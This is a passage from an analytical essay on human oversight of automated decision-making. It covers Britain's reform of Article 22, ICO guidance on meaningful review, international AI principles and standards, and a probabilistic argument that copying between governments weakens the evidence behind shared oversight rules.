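| Ordinary personal data | A machine may decide alone only under a contract, a specific law or explicit consent | A machine may decide alone on almost any lawful basis, with safeguards |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority |
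| Human intervention | Guaranteed where the organisation relies on a contract or consent | Guaranteed for every significant solely automated decision |

For most decisions, the Act moves human review from before the decision to after it. A lender can let software refuse applicants and have a person review only the cases of applicants who object. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 50 people. If a fifth of them complain and the reviewer corrects every mistake, ten get their loans. A reviewer who checked all the refusals beforehand would help as many people by catching one mistake in five. Which arrangement protects more people depends on how many complain and how many errors each kind of reviewer notices. The government did not estimate either rate in its discussions of Article 22 in 2021 and 2022.

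Under the old rule, a company that wanted to automate decisions had an incentive to hire a token reviewer. It can now admit that a machine makes the decisions and offer an appeal, which may be better than a sham review. But Article 22C provides for "human intervention" without repeating the word "meaningful", so the quality of the appeal depends on guidance and any later regulations.

Parliament demanded more of the police. They may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, whether or not anyone complains. In the same section of the Act, Parliament demanded much less of the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a human the opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, apparently even if the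 human never uses it.

### The price of losing adequacy

In 2021 the government thought it "perfectly possible and reasonable" to expect to keep EU adequacy after reform, and pointed out that Israel had obtained it with a different data protection law. The UK government (2021) also estimated that the proposed reforms would bring a net benefit of £1.04 billion over ten years whatever the EU decided.

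The loss would still have hurt. HR Policy Global quotes a 2022 official estimate that ending adequacy would cost businesses £190 million to £460 million in one-off legal work, and £210 million to £410 million a year in lost exports. We can compare this with the expected benefits of the first bill. The government valued average benefits of £714 million a year at £5.9 billion in total, so each pound a year was worth about £8.28 over the whole period. On that basis, losing adequacy would have cost:

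- at the low end, 0.19 + (8.28 × 0.21) ≈ £1.9 billion;
- at the high end, 0.46 + (8.28 × 0.41) ≈ £3.9 billion.

That is between a third and two-thirds of the bill's benefits. The comparison somewhat overstates the damage, because a company that loses export revenue also saves the cost of serving those customers, but the damage would still be too large for any minister to ignore. The law firm Blake Morgan, in *Data: a new direction*, thought the more modest reforms the government chose in 2022 reduced the risk.

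It is less clear that adequacy depended on this safeguard. The EU had accepted the American Safe Harbor scheme without one, and in 2019 it granted adequacy to Japan, which has no general rule on automated decisions. Still, removing a right that Europeans already had might have looked worse to the EU than never having had it. The Commission renewed Britain's adequacy in December 2025, after Parliament relaxed the rule. Open Rights Group (2025), a British campaign organisation, had argued that the Commission's draft decision severely underestimated the effect of changes to the human-rights basis of British data protection law. The renewal suggests that Britain had more room to depart from Article 22 than its ministers could safely assume in 2022, though it doesn't show that the EU would have accepted outright removal.

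### The regulator's test of meaningful involvement

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had been working on the meaning of human involvement for years before Parliament put it in the Act. In a 2019 blog post, the ICO summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, on which it then sat with the EU's national regulators. Reviewers had to weigh the system's recommendation, have the "authority and competence" to reject it, and not apply it routinely. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) adds that they had to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding it. Organisations were to monitor reviewers who routinely agreed with the system. If those reviewers could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, the decisions might count as solely automated.

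Monitoring how often reviewers agree with a system is sensible, but the agreement rate alone shows little about how well they catch errors. If a system is right 95 times in 100, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95 times. A reviewer who rejects five outputs at random will also agree 95 times, even though most of the rejected outputs will be correct. To tell the two reviewers apart, an organisation has to know which outputs were wrong. It could, for example, slip cases with known errors into the queue.

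The ICO published new draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office opened consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026). The draft will also inform a statutory code of practice. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the chapter that defines meaningful involvement, a reviewer should:

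- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, before anyone applies it, and the organisation should keep a record. Spot checks are not enough, and neither is having designed the system. The QCOVID arrangement would probably fail this standard, because the algorithm added people to the list automatically, and a doctor's ability to remove them later is not a review of each case in advance.

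The draft is stricter than anything in Article 22, but its last criterion directs the reviewer to the data behind the decision, which may be wrong. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught errors because they had correct information where the tool's was wrong. In one of the ICO's own examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but if the clock is faulty, the manager will see the same faulty times, and only a conversation with the employee is likely to reveal the problem.

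That chapter does not mention automation bias, and neither does the list of risks in the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), which covers bias in algorithms, opaque systems and vulnerable people. The omission is odd, because the ICO's separate guidance on AI, first published in 2020, discusses the problem. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), uses surveys, public attitudes and the ICO's own audits to explain why new guidance was needed, and cites no experiments on overseers. The ICO considered commissioning a review of technical and organisational measures, which might have examined what helps reviewers. It gave this option the top rating for managing risk but rejected it as too demanding.

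The surveys are also less reassuring about human oversight than they look. Only 1 per cent of British businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, and the ICO inferred that many other systems retain some human involvement. In a survey of companies using AI, 84 per cent said they checked its outputs and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. Yet Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* explains that many of these employers described their tools as decision support, although there was often no meaningful human involvement. Thirty employers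 are not a representative sample, but the finding is a good reason to distrust figures that depend on how companies classify their own systems.

### Principles for regulators and a playbook for officials

In 2022 the government promised to align its reform of Article 22 with a forthcoming white paper on AI. That paper, published in March 2023, set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors:

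- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress.

Human oversight is not one of the principles. The accountability principle calls for effective oversight of how organisations supply and use AI, but a board of directors or an audit could provide that. Contestability comes closest, since it means people should be able to challenge a harmful decision where appropriate. This resembles the approach Parliament later took in Article 22C, where a human becomes involved after someone objects.

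The government asked more of its own staff. In February 2025 the Government Digital Service published the AI Playbook, which lists ten principles for officials. The fourth is to have "meaningful human control at the right stages". Under the playbook, officials should make sure people validate high-risk decisions influenced by AI. Where nobody can check each output in time, as with a chatbot, they should test the product thoroughly before launch and keep checking it in use. But the playbook is guidance, and a claimant cannot sue a department for ignoring it.

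A job applicant rejected by a private company's software can therefore demand human intervention under the Act, but the five principles give no general right to have a person decide. The playbook recommends that a person exercise judgement before a high-risk decision, so a benefit claimant should in theory get this.

### Independent judgement or an inherited template

The strongest sign that Britain judged the rule for itself is that it seriously considered abolishing it. The government published a proposal to remove the rule, invited objections and explained why it kept it, which few other adopters of the European limit have done. Britain then allowed most of the decisions that Article 22 restricts, changing the rule's central feature. A government that was only imitating Europe would have had no reason to make that change.

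The wording, however, suggests imitation. Article 22C still lets people "obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", nine consecutive words from the GDPR. It also keeps the threshold of "similarly significant" effects. In 2019 the ICO wrote that a reviewer's involvement should be "active and not just a token gesture", summarising guidance it shared with European regulators, and its 2026 draft uses the same seven words. The ICO's contacts with those regulators partly explain this, since it had been a member of the European board and did not discard its earlier work when Britain left.

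Ministers also intended the new law to resemble the old one. In 2021 they set out the principle that organisations complying with the existing rules should "still be largely compliant" with the new ones. This helped businesses, but it meant that the drafters started from the European text and had to justify each departure. When ministers wrote principles for AI in 2023 without an inherited text, they left out human oversight. The omission may point to imitation in the earlier law, but the white paper covered every kind of AI, including many systems that make no decisions about individuals, and a general requirement for human review would have suited those poorly.

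The timing does not suggest hurried copying. Nearly five years passed between the taskforce's report and the new articles taking effect, enough time to commission a trial of human reviewers. The reasons ministers gave were mostly domestic, and concerned growth, legal certainty and public trust. They also admitted that the evidence was thin, but settled on the new rule without testing whether reviewers catch errors.

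Britain therefore made its own rule for when a machine may decide alone, but took its idea of the human reviewer's role largely from Europe. Its decision to keep human review is some evidence that the public values the safeguard, because respondents defended it when the government was ready to drop it. The decision is much weaker evidence that reviewers catch errors. The ICO or the government could get better evidence by comparing the appeals people bring under Article 22C with the results of reviewing every decision in advance.

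## International principles and technical standards

Britain rewrote an international rule to suit itself. But international bodies usually promote uniformity, because governments and companies support them to make national rules and business practices more alike. When several of these bodies recommend human oversight, their agreement may only reflect that goal. It is evidence for human oversight only if some of them examined the safeguard separately, or if the process that brought them into agreement tested it.

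### How these bodies reach agreement

The OECD works through governments. Its AI Principles are not legally binding, but countries that adhere to them are expected to do their best to carry them out. According to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and campaign groups met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to help develop the principles. An OECD committee turned their work into a draft in March, and ministers adopted it in May. A month later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed principles drawn from the same text. By May 2024 there were 47 adherents, including the EU (OECD, 2024). A permanent working party now oversees the OECD's work on AI policy. The OECD's *About AIGO* explains that its members are mainly the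 officials responsible for AI policy in their own countries, so the people who agree on an international principle may later write the national version.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, wrote its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) on instructions from Congress. It held workshops and took public comments on drafts. The framework is voluntary for companies.

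The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also write voluntary standards. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to a joint committee on AI called SC 42. A draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The European organisations CEN and CENELEC work in a similar way, but once they adopt a European standard, the national bodies of 34 countries must publish it and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. One decision therefore produces 34 national standards, including a British one, because Britain's standards body remained a member after Brexit.

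These organisations can align their texts in several ways. A committee can give another organisation liaison status, which lets its representatives read and comment on drafts, normally without a vote. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO/IEC standard as their own, as they did with the one on AI terminology. Where two texts still differ, an organisation can publish a crosswalk, a table showing how their parts correspond. A company that has recorded who may switch off its recruitment software can then see where the same record fits in a second framework.

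### The oversight clauses

| Text | Wording on oversight | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles, 2019 | "capacity for human determination" | Replaced in 2024 |
| OECD Principles, 2024 | "capacity for human agency and oversight" | Not binding |
| NIST framework, 2023 | "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented" | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Reviewers may have "authority to override decisions made by the AI system" | Voluntary, with certification |
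| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Still a draft at the end of 2025 |
| European standard prEN 18229-1 | "Logging, transparency and human oversight" (from the title) | Still a draft at the end of 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" | Binding on states that ratify it |

The OECD's new wording, "human agency and oversight", matches the title of the first requirement in the EU's 2019 Ethics Guidelines. Digital Policy Alert also records the new wording in its comparison of the two OECD versions. The old phrase, "human determination", shared only the word "human" with the EU's title, so the change reduced the Jaccard distance from 0.8 to 0. Four matching words would normally be weak evidence of copying, but the EU's title was well known by 2024, so the OECD very probably took the phrase from it, directly or through a later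 document.

In a report to its governing council explaining the change, the OECD (2024) warned that people might use AI for purposes its designers never intended, or misuse it deliberately or by accident. It suggested that the principle should therefore call for safeguards, including human oversight. These reasons had little to do with how well overseers perform, and the explanation cited no study of overseers. The argument for oversight works for some accidents, since a supervisor may notice that a clerk is using a tool for a task it cannot do. It works badly for deliberate misuse, because a fraudster who makes fake videos with AI is already a human in control of the system.

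The 2024 revision also says that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD attributed this addition to discussions about humans losing control of AI, especially at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Governments had good reason to prepare for this danger before it materialised, but the summit did not test whether anyone could intervene in time.

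NIST is more cautious about what human oversight adds. Its framework recommends mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that performs badly, but NIST says in an appendix that some systems, such as those that compress video, may need no human oversight. It also warns there that in some tasks AI can amplify people's biases, so that the two together make more biased decisions than either would alone. Experimenters have found results of this kind, but most of the laws and policies described so far do not mention them. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much oversight a system needs, but by including the word "assessed" in its main clause, it at least asks the organisation to examine what it has set up.

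ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and covers matters such as policies, responsibilities, records and internal audits. Its guidance suggests deciding where "meaningful human oversight" belongs in a system's life cycle. A company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, the auditor might check that the hospital had chosen and trained reviewers and kept records of their work. The standard does not require anyone to give those reviewers scans with known errors and count how many they catch. A related document, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers engineering questions such as how a person takes control of an automated system and hands it back.

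The European standards will have more legal force. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the matching requirement of the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management. That month CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. These included publishing a standard as soon as members approved it in the consultation vote, without the usual second vote. When the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties in November 2025, no standard was ready to support Article 14.

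The European Commission's Joint Research Centre advised in 2024 that existing international standards tend to address risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. The European committee therefore wrote its own standard on quality management instead of adopting the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. This is fairly good evidence that the committee examined the international text before deciding what to borrow, although the objection was about whom the standard protects, not whether its safeguards work.

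### Shared experts, definitions and crosswalks

Nozha Boujemaa is the clearest personal link between the EU and OECD principles. According to her OECD biography, she was vice-chair of the EU's expert group, led the development of its Ethics Guidelines, and coordinated work on trustworthy AI principles at the OECD. The OECD's list of participants confirms that she belonged to its 2018–19 expert group and co-led one of its subgroups. Each group had more than 50 members, so her membership alone shows only a small overlap. But she held a central position in both, and the groups worked at the same time, with the EU's group publishing a draft in December 2018, between the first and last of the OECD group's meetings.

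The same list includes two European Commission officials, Irina Orssich and Jean-Yves Roger, and senior figures from UNESCO and the engineering association IEEE. Wael Diab, who chaired SC 42, contributed to the subgroups. So where the OECD and ISO make similar recommendations, the two organizations have had some opportunity to exchange ideas.

Wonki Min, who chaired the OECD group, was a South Korean vice-minister. The OECD later listed South Korea among the countries that had built their AI strategies and governance frameworks on its Principles. The Principles are therefore a plausible source for the short oversight clause in South Korea's AI Basic Act, but these connections do not establish where the drafters found it.

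Other links came too late to explain the 2019 texts. Catelijne Muller, a former member of the EU group, later joined an OECD network of AI experts that began in 2020. The OECD's biographical page, *Catelijne Muller*, also lists her as a member of a delegation to the Council of Europe's AI committee. The OECD network had 88 members when she joined, including people nominated by the European Commission, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, according to ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller becomes member of OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE.AI)*. Juraj Čorba, who has chaired the OECD's working party on AI, also led Slovakia's negotiations on both the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention. These bodies are supposed to have such contacts, which would be a problem only if someone counted the OECD, the EU and the Council of Europe as three separate panels of experts.

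Borrowing is easiest to prove for definitions. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 text and an ISO/IEC standard. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention then adopted the new version. But texts that share a definition can still differ on what an overseer must do.

Borrowing can also make support for a text look stronger than it is, as in the OECD's 2024 report. The OECD presented the AI Act and NIST's framework as evidence of its influence because both had used its work. A few pages later, it proposed adding privacy to the title of one of its principles, partly to match the priorities in those same two documents. Each text can then cite the others as support without new evidence on whether the safeguard works.

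The EU and the United States also set out to share a vocabulary. Their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides, adopted a joint plan on trustworthy AI in December 2022 and published a list of 65 common terms in May 2023. Shared terms help companies that sell the same software in both markets. They also make similar wording weaker evidence that one side copied the other's rules, because drafters on both sides can take the same terms from the list.

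NIST's crosswalks connect its framework to the OECD Principles, the proposed AI Act, ISO/IEC standards and guidance from Singapore and Japan, among others. They show that officials studied one another's documents closely, but they are poor evidence of how the documents came to be alike. People who write crosswalks are looking for correspondences, and they can put two entries in the same row even if one requires a person to approve every decision and the other requires only a stop button.

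### Surveys of principles and national strategies

Before most governments had legislated on AI, companies, campaign groups and public bodies published dozens of statements of principle. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) examined 84 of them. No principle appeared in all 84, but 73 mentioned transparency and 68 mentioned justice or fairness. The paper grouped the contents under 11 principles, and human oversight was not one of them. The nearest was freedom and autonomy, which appeared in 34 documents.

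A second survey, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020), found much more support. It examined 36 prominent documents and found "human control of technology" in 69 per cent, or about 25. This category included the right to have a person review an automated decision, the right to opt out of one, and general statements that people should stay in control. The two surveys are compatible because they covered different documents and used different categories. Together they suggest that human control was a common idea by 2019, but less common than transparency and often vague.

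Neither figure counts independent opinions. The 36 documents included both the OECD's principles and the G20's, which came from the OECD's text. If both were among the 25 that mentioned human control, removing the G20 version leaves 24 out of 35, which is still 69 per cent. That percentage measures how many documents contain an idea, not how many groups thought of it. Fjeld and several of her co-authors worked at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two members in the OECD's expert group, so some of the people counting the principles were close colleagues of people writing them.

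For the latest survey, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) read 74 national AI strategies published between 2017 and 2025. They recorded which goals, methods and principles each one contained.

| Element | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
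| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |

Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments agree more on the language of ethics than on commitments to put it into practice, and warn that this could amount to "ethics washing". Fewer than 35 strategies mentioned human dignity, which is one of the main reasons legislators give for human oversight, but the researchers did not record human oversight itself. "Ethical use" could include both a strategy that promised human review of every benefit refusal and one that only promised to respect privacy. The figure of 68 therefore does not measure support for human oversight. The survey also counted updated strategies separately and excluded those not available in English.

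The study's regional findings have a timing problem. Faveri and Bhasin found the closest match between regional and national strategies in Africa, and suggested that governments with little capacity of their own had used the African Union's strategy as a template. But the African Union adopted its strategy in July 2024 and Mauritius published its own in 2018, so any resemblance between those two must have another cause. The EU strategy in the comparison dates from 2025, when at most six of the 74 national strategies appeared. The regional bodies may have borrowed from their members, or both may have borrowed from the OECD. The researchers say the causes of convergence need more study.

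### The Council of Europe convention

The EU, the United States and Britain signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". That phrase does not include the word "human", so a country could comply partly through audits or a regulator, without putting a person in charge of each system. The convention is therefore weaker evidence of agreement on human oversight than its subject suggests.

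The EU tried to shape the treaty. In November 2022 its member governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate for the EU. Under the draft instructions, the Commission was to seek a text fully compatible with the AI Act, with an important role for technical standards. Almada and Radu argued in 2024 that the EU was steering the convention towards the AI Act's approach and might weaken the convention as a result. As Crum summarises it, their larger argument is that the AI Act relies on product safety law, which is too limited to protect fundamental rights. Product safety law suits risks that an engineer can measure, such as how often a machine injures its operator, but is much less suited to harms such as the loss of a fair hearing. If other countries adopted the same model, they would have the same problem.

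The instructions are good evidence of what the EU wanted but weaker evidence of the outcome. Almada and Radu wrote before the final text existed. The finished convention sets out broad principles and contains none of Article 14's detail. It also lets each country choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks they pose in other ways. The EU had to bargain with 19 other Council of Europe members and with observers such as the United States and Japan. It does not seem to have exported its rule, at least on human oversight.

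### Pooled expertise and missing tests

Supporters of consensus procedures have a good case. A national ministry might have two or three officials who understand AI, while the OECD's group brought together engineers, trade unionists, privacy campaigners and officials from more than 20 countries. A trade unionist may know that reviewers work to a quota, and an engineer may know that a stop button would leave a machine in a dangerous state. Members of a standards committee can object to a clause, and its leaders have to try to resolve the objection. A text approved through this process has had more scrutiny than most ministries could give it, and a country that adopts it without further study may be using its limited time sensibly.

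Consensus on a text shows that nobody important objected strongly enough to stop it, and vague texts are easier to agree on. The OECD asks for safeguards "appropriate to the context", a phrase that a government that wants a human to approve every decision can accept as readily as one that wants an annual audit. Consensus procedures also favour organisations that can afford to send staff to meetings for several years. Experts who agree in one body often take the same view to the next. Andrea Renda, for example, was a member of the EU's expert group and then led the study that supported the Commission's impact assessment of the AI Act. His experience was a good reason to choose him, but the study was not a fresh outside opinion.

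All of these bodies can adopt a clause on oversight without evidence that overseers catch errors. ISO and IEC say that standards should rest on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience", but their members vote on the text and don't need to see a trial. The European Commission checks whether a draft European standard meets its own request and the law. NIST published its framework before evaluating the framework's effectiveness, and wrote in it that such evaluations "will be part of future NIST activities".

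The OECD reviews its Principles, but its evidence is mostly about adoption. In 2024 it concluded that countries had made progress on the principle that includes human oversight, citing ethics guidelines, impact assessments, quality labels and projects to reduce bias. These show that governments were active, but not whether, for example, claimants became less likely to lose a benefit through a computer's mistake. The OECD expects the next review within five years of the 2024 revision and later ones at least every ten years, which is slow for a technology that changes every few months.

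Standards for physical products often demand more than standards for human oversight do. A bicycle helmet standard, for example, requires the manufacturer to drop a helmet onto an anvil and measure the shock to a dummy head. A standard for human oversight could similarly require a company to test its reviewers on cases with known errors and report the results. The committee writing the standard would still have to argue about the pass mark, but the argument would be about how well reviewers must catch errors.

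### Harmonisation on the five checks

Shared wording and contacts between the drafting bodies suggest that their rules are connected. The OECD's 2024 phrase almost certainly came from Europe, and many of the same people and institutions took part in several drafting groups. But the bodies did not all copy one clause. NIST and ISO describe processes that an organisation should manage, the EU lists abilities that an overseer must have, and the Council of Europe does not mention a human overseer.

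The OECD adopted its new wording in May 2024, before the AI Act became law, so it could not have learned from the Act's results. Officials could have learned from experiments or older rules, but the OECD's stated reasons were misuse, loss of control and the wish to keep its Principles relevant. International bodies also value compatible rules because they let a company sell in more countries with one set of records. That is a legitimate aim, and Holzinger and Knill's term for it, "harmonisation", describes these texts better than "imitation".

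The weakest part of the standard-setters' record is their response to new evidence, although NIST's warning about biased human–AI teams is an exception. If regulators are to learn from one another's experiments, as Crum suggests they might, they will need a way to compare results. The OECD already has part of one. By January 2024 its public database held 1,020 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, which officials were invited to update twice a year. The details it collects include descriptions, budgets and target groups. If it also collected figures on how well overseers perform, governments choosing an oversight rule could compare those figures as well as the texts of the rules.

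## What copying does to the strength of a shared rule

In 2005 the US Supreme Court ended the death penalty for crimes committed by people under 18, and pointed out that no other country still officially allowed it. Many American lawyers objected that foreign practice has no place in interpreting the US Constitution. In *The Law of Other States* (2006), the American law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein defended considering foreign practice, arguing that if most states believe something to be true, there is reason to think it is. Rosenkranz points out in *Condorcet and the Constitution* that they meant this to apply to legislators as well as judges. If they are right, a parliament deciding whether to require human oversight of AI should take some notice of how many others already do.

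### When agreement is evidence

The argument relies on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns a jury voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the jurors judge independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows. When each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time in a jury of three, 71 per cent in a jury of seven, and about 98 per cent in a jury of 101. If each juror is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a jury of seven is right 29 per cent of the time, and larger juries do even worse.

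Posner and Sunstein therefore attached three conditions. Each state must have made a judgement using its own information, the states must have faced similar problems, and they must have decided independently.

Many adopters of human-oversight rules made no judgement of their own about whether oversight works. The eight EU members in Green's survey that wrote the GDPR into national law had to apply it anyway. Other governments deliberated about whether oversight is fair, not whether it works. In 1990, for example, the European Commission argued on grounds of fairness and dignity that people should take part in decisions about themselves. A hundred governments could agree with that without providing any evidence that reviewers catch errors. Officials who did claim that oversight reduces harm rarely had a test to support the claim, so their agreement is mainly evidence that they found it plausible.

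The similarity condition is also a problem because oversight rules give the overseer different jobs. Anyone who counts Canada's directive, the EU AI Act and Colorado's 2024 act as three votes for human oversight is combining answers to different questions. Countries also differ in how many staff they can afford. *Mind the gap* (Beck, Jones and Knaack, 2019) describes the same problem in banking, where a small group of regulators, largely from advanced economies, writes the international rules. Many poorer countries adopt these rules without adapting them, despite substantial costs and risks, partly because they worry about reputation and competition. A duty to provide trained reviewers may suit a well-staffed Danish benefits agency but achieve little in a district with three caseworkers.

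Rosenkranz based his criticism of Posner and Sunstein on the requirement in Condorcet's theorem that every juror answer the same question. The American Constitution divides decisions among two chambers of Congress, the states and local juries, which have different perspectives and answer subtly different questions. Rosenkranz concluded that the Constitution rules out interpreting it by foreign law. Posner and Sunstein (2007) replied in *On Learning from Others* that whether Condorcet influenced the framers has no bearing on whether his theorem gives courts a reason to consult foreign law.

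Their reply answers the historical part of the objection, since the theorem is true whatever the framers thought of it. Rosenkranz also discussed only constitutional interpretation, so his argument gives legislators no reason to ignore foreign statutes. But he was right that the jurors must answer the same question, and this requirement applies to statutes as much as to constitutions.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because governments can violate it without communicating. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The government keeps the advisers apart so they cannot influence one another. But if they all read the same published figures, and the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most will make the same mistake. The same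 will happen if they all interpret good figures with the same faulty theory.

Drafters of oversight rules have shared the theory that a competent person who looks at a machine's output will usually notice when it is wrong. If the theory is mistaken, it could mislead French, American and Korean officials even if they had never read each other's laws. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a version of Condorcet's jury theorem that allows for such common causes, in which larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but even a very large group can be wrong. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the shared theory is false and misleads nearly every government. Then confidence in their agreement cannot rise much above 70 per cent, however many governments agree and however carefully each of them deliberates.

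### How a cascade hides information

Governments can also stop judging independently when they watch one another. In an information cascade, later actors follow earlier ones and so add no information of their own, even though each may be acting sensibly.

Suppose governments decide one after another whether to adopt an oversight rule. Each commissions a study that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. Each can see what earlier governments decided, but not what their studies found. The first government follows its own study. If the second government's study conflicts with the first government's decision, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume the second follows its own study. So if both governments adopt the rule, an observer can infer that both studies favoured it.

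The third government now knows of two favourable studies. Even if its own study is unfavourable, the evidence is two to one for adoption, so it adopts the rule. The fourth government learns nothing from that decision, because the third would have adopted the rule whatever its study found. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every government after it. Fifty countries might adopt the rule on the strength of two studies, while dozens of unfavourable ones remain unpublished.

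If the rule is unsound, the first two studies will both support it 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and everyone will adopt it. If the first two governments disagree, the process in effect starts again, which raises the chance that a long line of governments settles on the wrong answer to about 31 per cent (0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.36)). If 101 governments judged independently with the same quality of evidence, the majority would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time.

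However, cascades are easy to break because little evidence supports them. One large, well-publicised trial could outweigh the two original studies and change the decision of every government that came later. Governments could also prevent cascades by publishing what they found as well as what they decided. When British ministers admitted in 2021 that they had little evidence on Article 22, they helped other countries judge whether to follow Britain.

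Concern for reputation makes a cascade of copying harder to break. A government that adopts a rule to look responsible has no study on file to support it, and may ignore discouraging trial results until acting on them becomes respectable.

### What seven adoptions are worth

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much copying matters. Suppose a government adopts a sound oversight rule with probability 0.6 and an unsound one with probability 0.4. Each adoption is then 1.5 times as likely if the rule is sound (0.6 ÷ 0.4). Someone who starts with even odds and sees seven independent adoptions should multiply the odds by 1.5 seven times:

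1.5⁷ ≈ 17.1, so the probability that the rule is sound is 17.1 ÷ 18.1 ≈ 94.5 per cent

If one government decided on the rule and six copied it, only the first decision counts as evidence. The odds are then 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent judgements that would be as informative as *n* correlated ones, where *r* is the correlation between any two of them:

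Effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number is *n* when *r* is 0 and 1 when *r* is 1. With seven governments and a correlation of 0.5, it is 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75.

| How the seven adoptions came about | Effective number of judgements | Probability that the rule is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 7 | 94.5% |
| With a correlation of 0.1 | 4.4 | 85% |
| In a cascade that began after two decisions | 2 | 69% |
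| With a correlation of 0.5 | 1.75 | 67% |
| One decision, copied six times | 1 | 60% |

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much more likely governments are to adopt a sound oversight rule than an unsound one, or how strongly their decisions correlate. The measures of textual similarity described earlier can't supply *r* either, because similar wording does not prove copying.

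The formula is also only an approximation, because the result depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose there is an even chance that the seven governments all copied one decision and an even chance that they all judged separately. The correlation is again 0.5, but the probability that the rule is sound is 61 per cent instead of 67. Seven separate judges would seldom all agree on evidence this weak, so their unanimity makes it more likely that they copied.

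Adding more adopters does little to raise the effective number, which approaches 1 ÷ *r* as *n* grows. With a correlation of 0.5, even 200 governments would count as fewer than two judgements. If we treat the eleven laws in Green's survey that enact or implement EU rules as one decision, his twenty laws on solely automated decisions shrink to ten. If those ten had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 1.8 judgements, hardly more than the seven in the table do.

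If seven governments adopted the rule but five others considered and rejected it, the refusals would cancel five of the adoptions, and the probability would fall from 94.5 per cent to 69. Lists of adopters such as Green's leave out refusals, so they tend to make a rule look better supported than it is.

Human oversight is also popular with voters and places little burden on agencies if nobody checks how well it works, so each adoption is weaker evidence that the rule is sound. Suppose governments adopt a sound oversight rule 90 per cent of the time and an unsound one 80 per cent of the time. Seven independent adoptions would then raise the probability that the rule is sound from 50 per cent to only about 70 per cent. A single refusal would cancel nearly six adoptions, because governments would be twice as likely to refuse an unsound rule as a sound one. A government that examined human oversight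 closely and rejected it would therefore deserve more attention than the next several that adopt it.

### Whether every version fails together

People who call a widely shared rule "robust" may mean that it works, that its versions are unlikely to fail together, or that it will survive political pressure. Copying affects each of these differently.

Copying does not change whether a rule works. If a reviewer in Lyon with ten seconds per file misses most errors, a reviewer in Nairobi with the same ten seconds probably will too.

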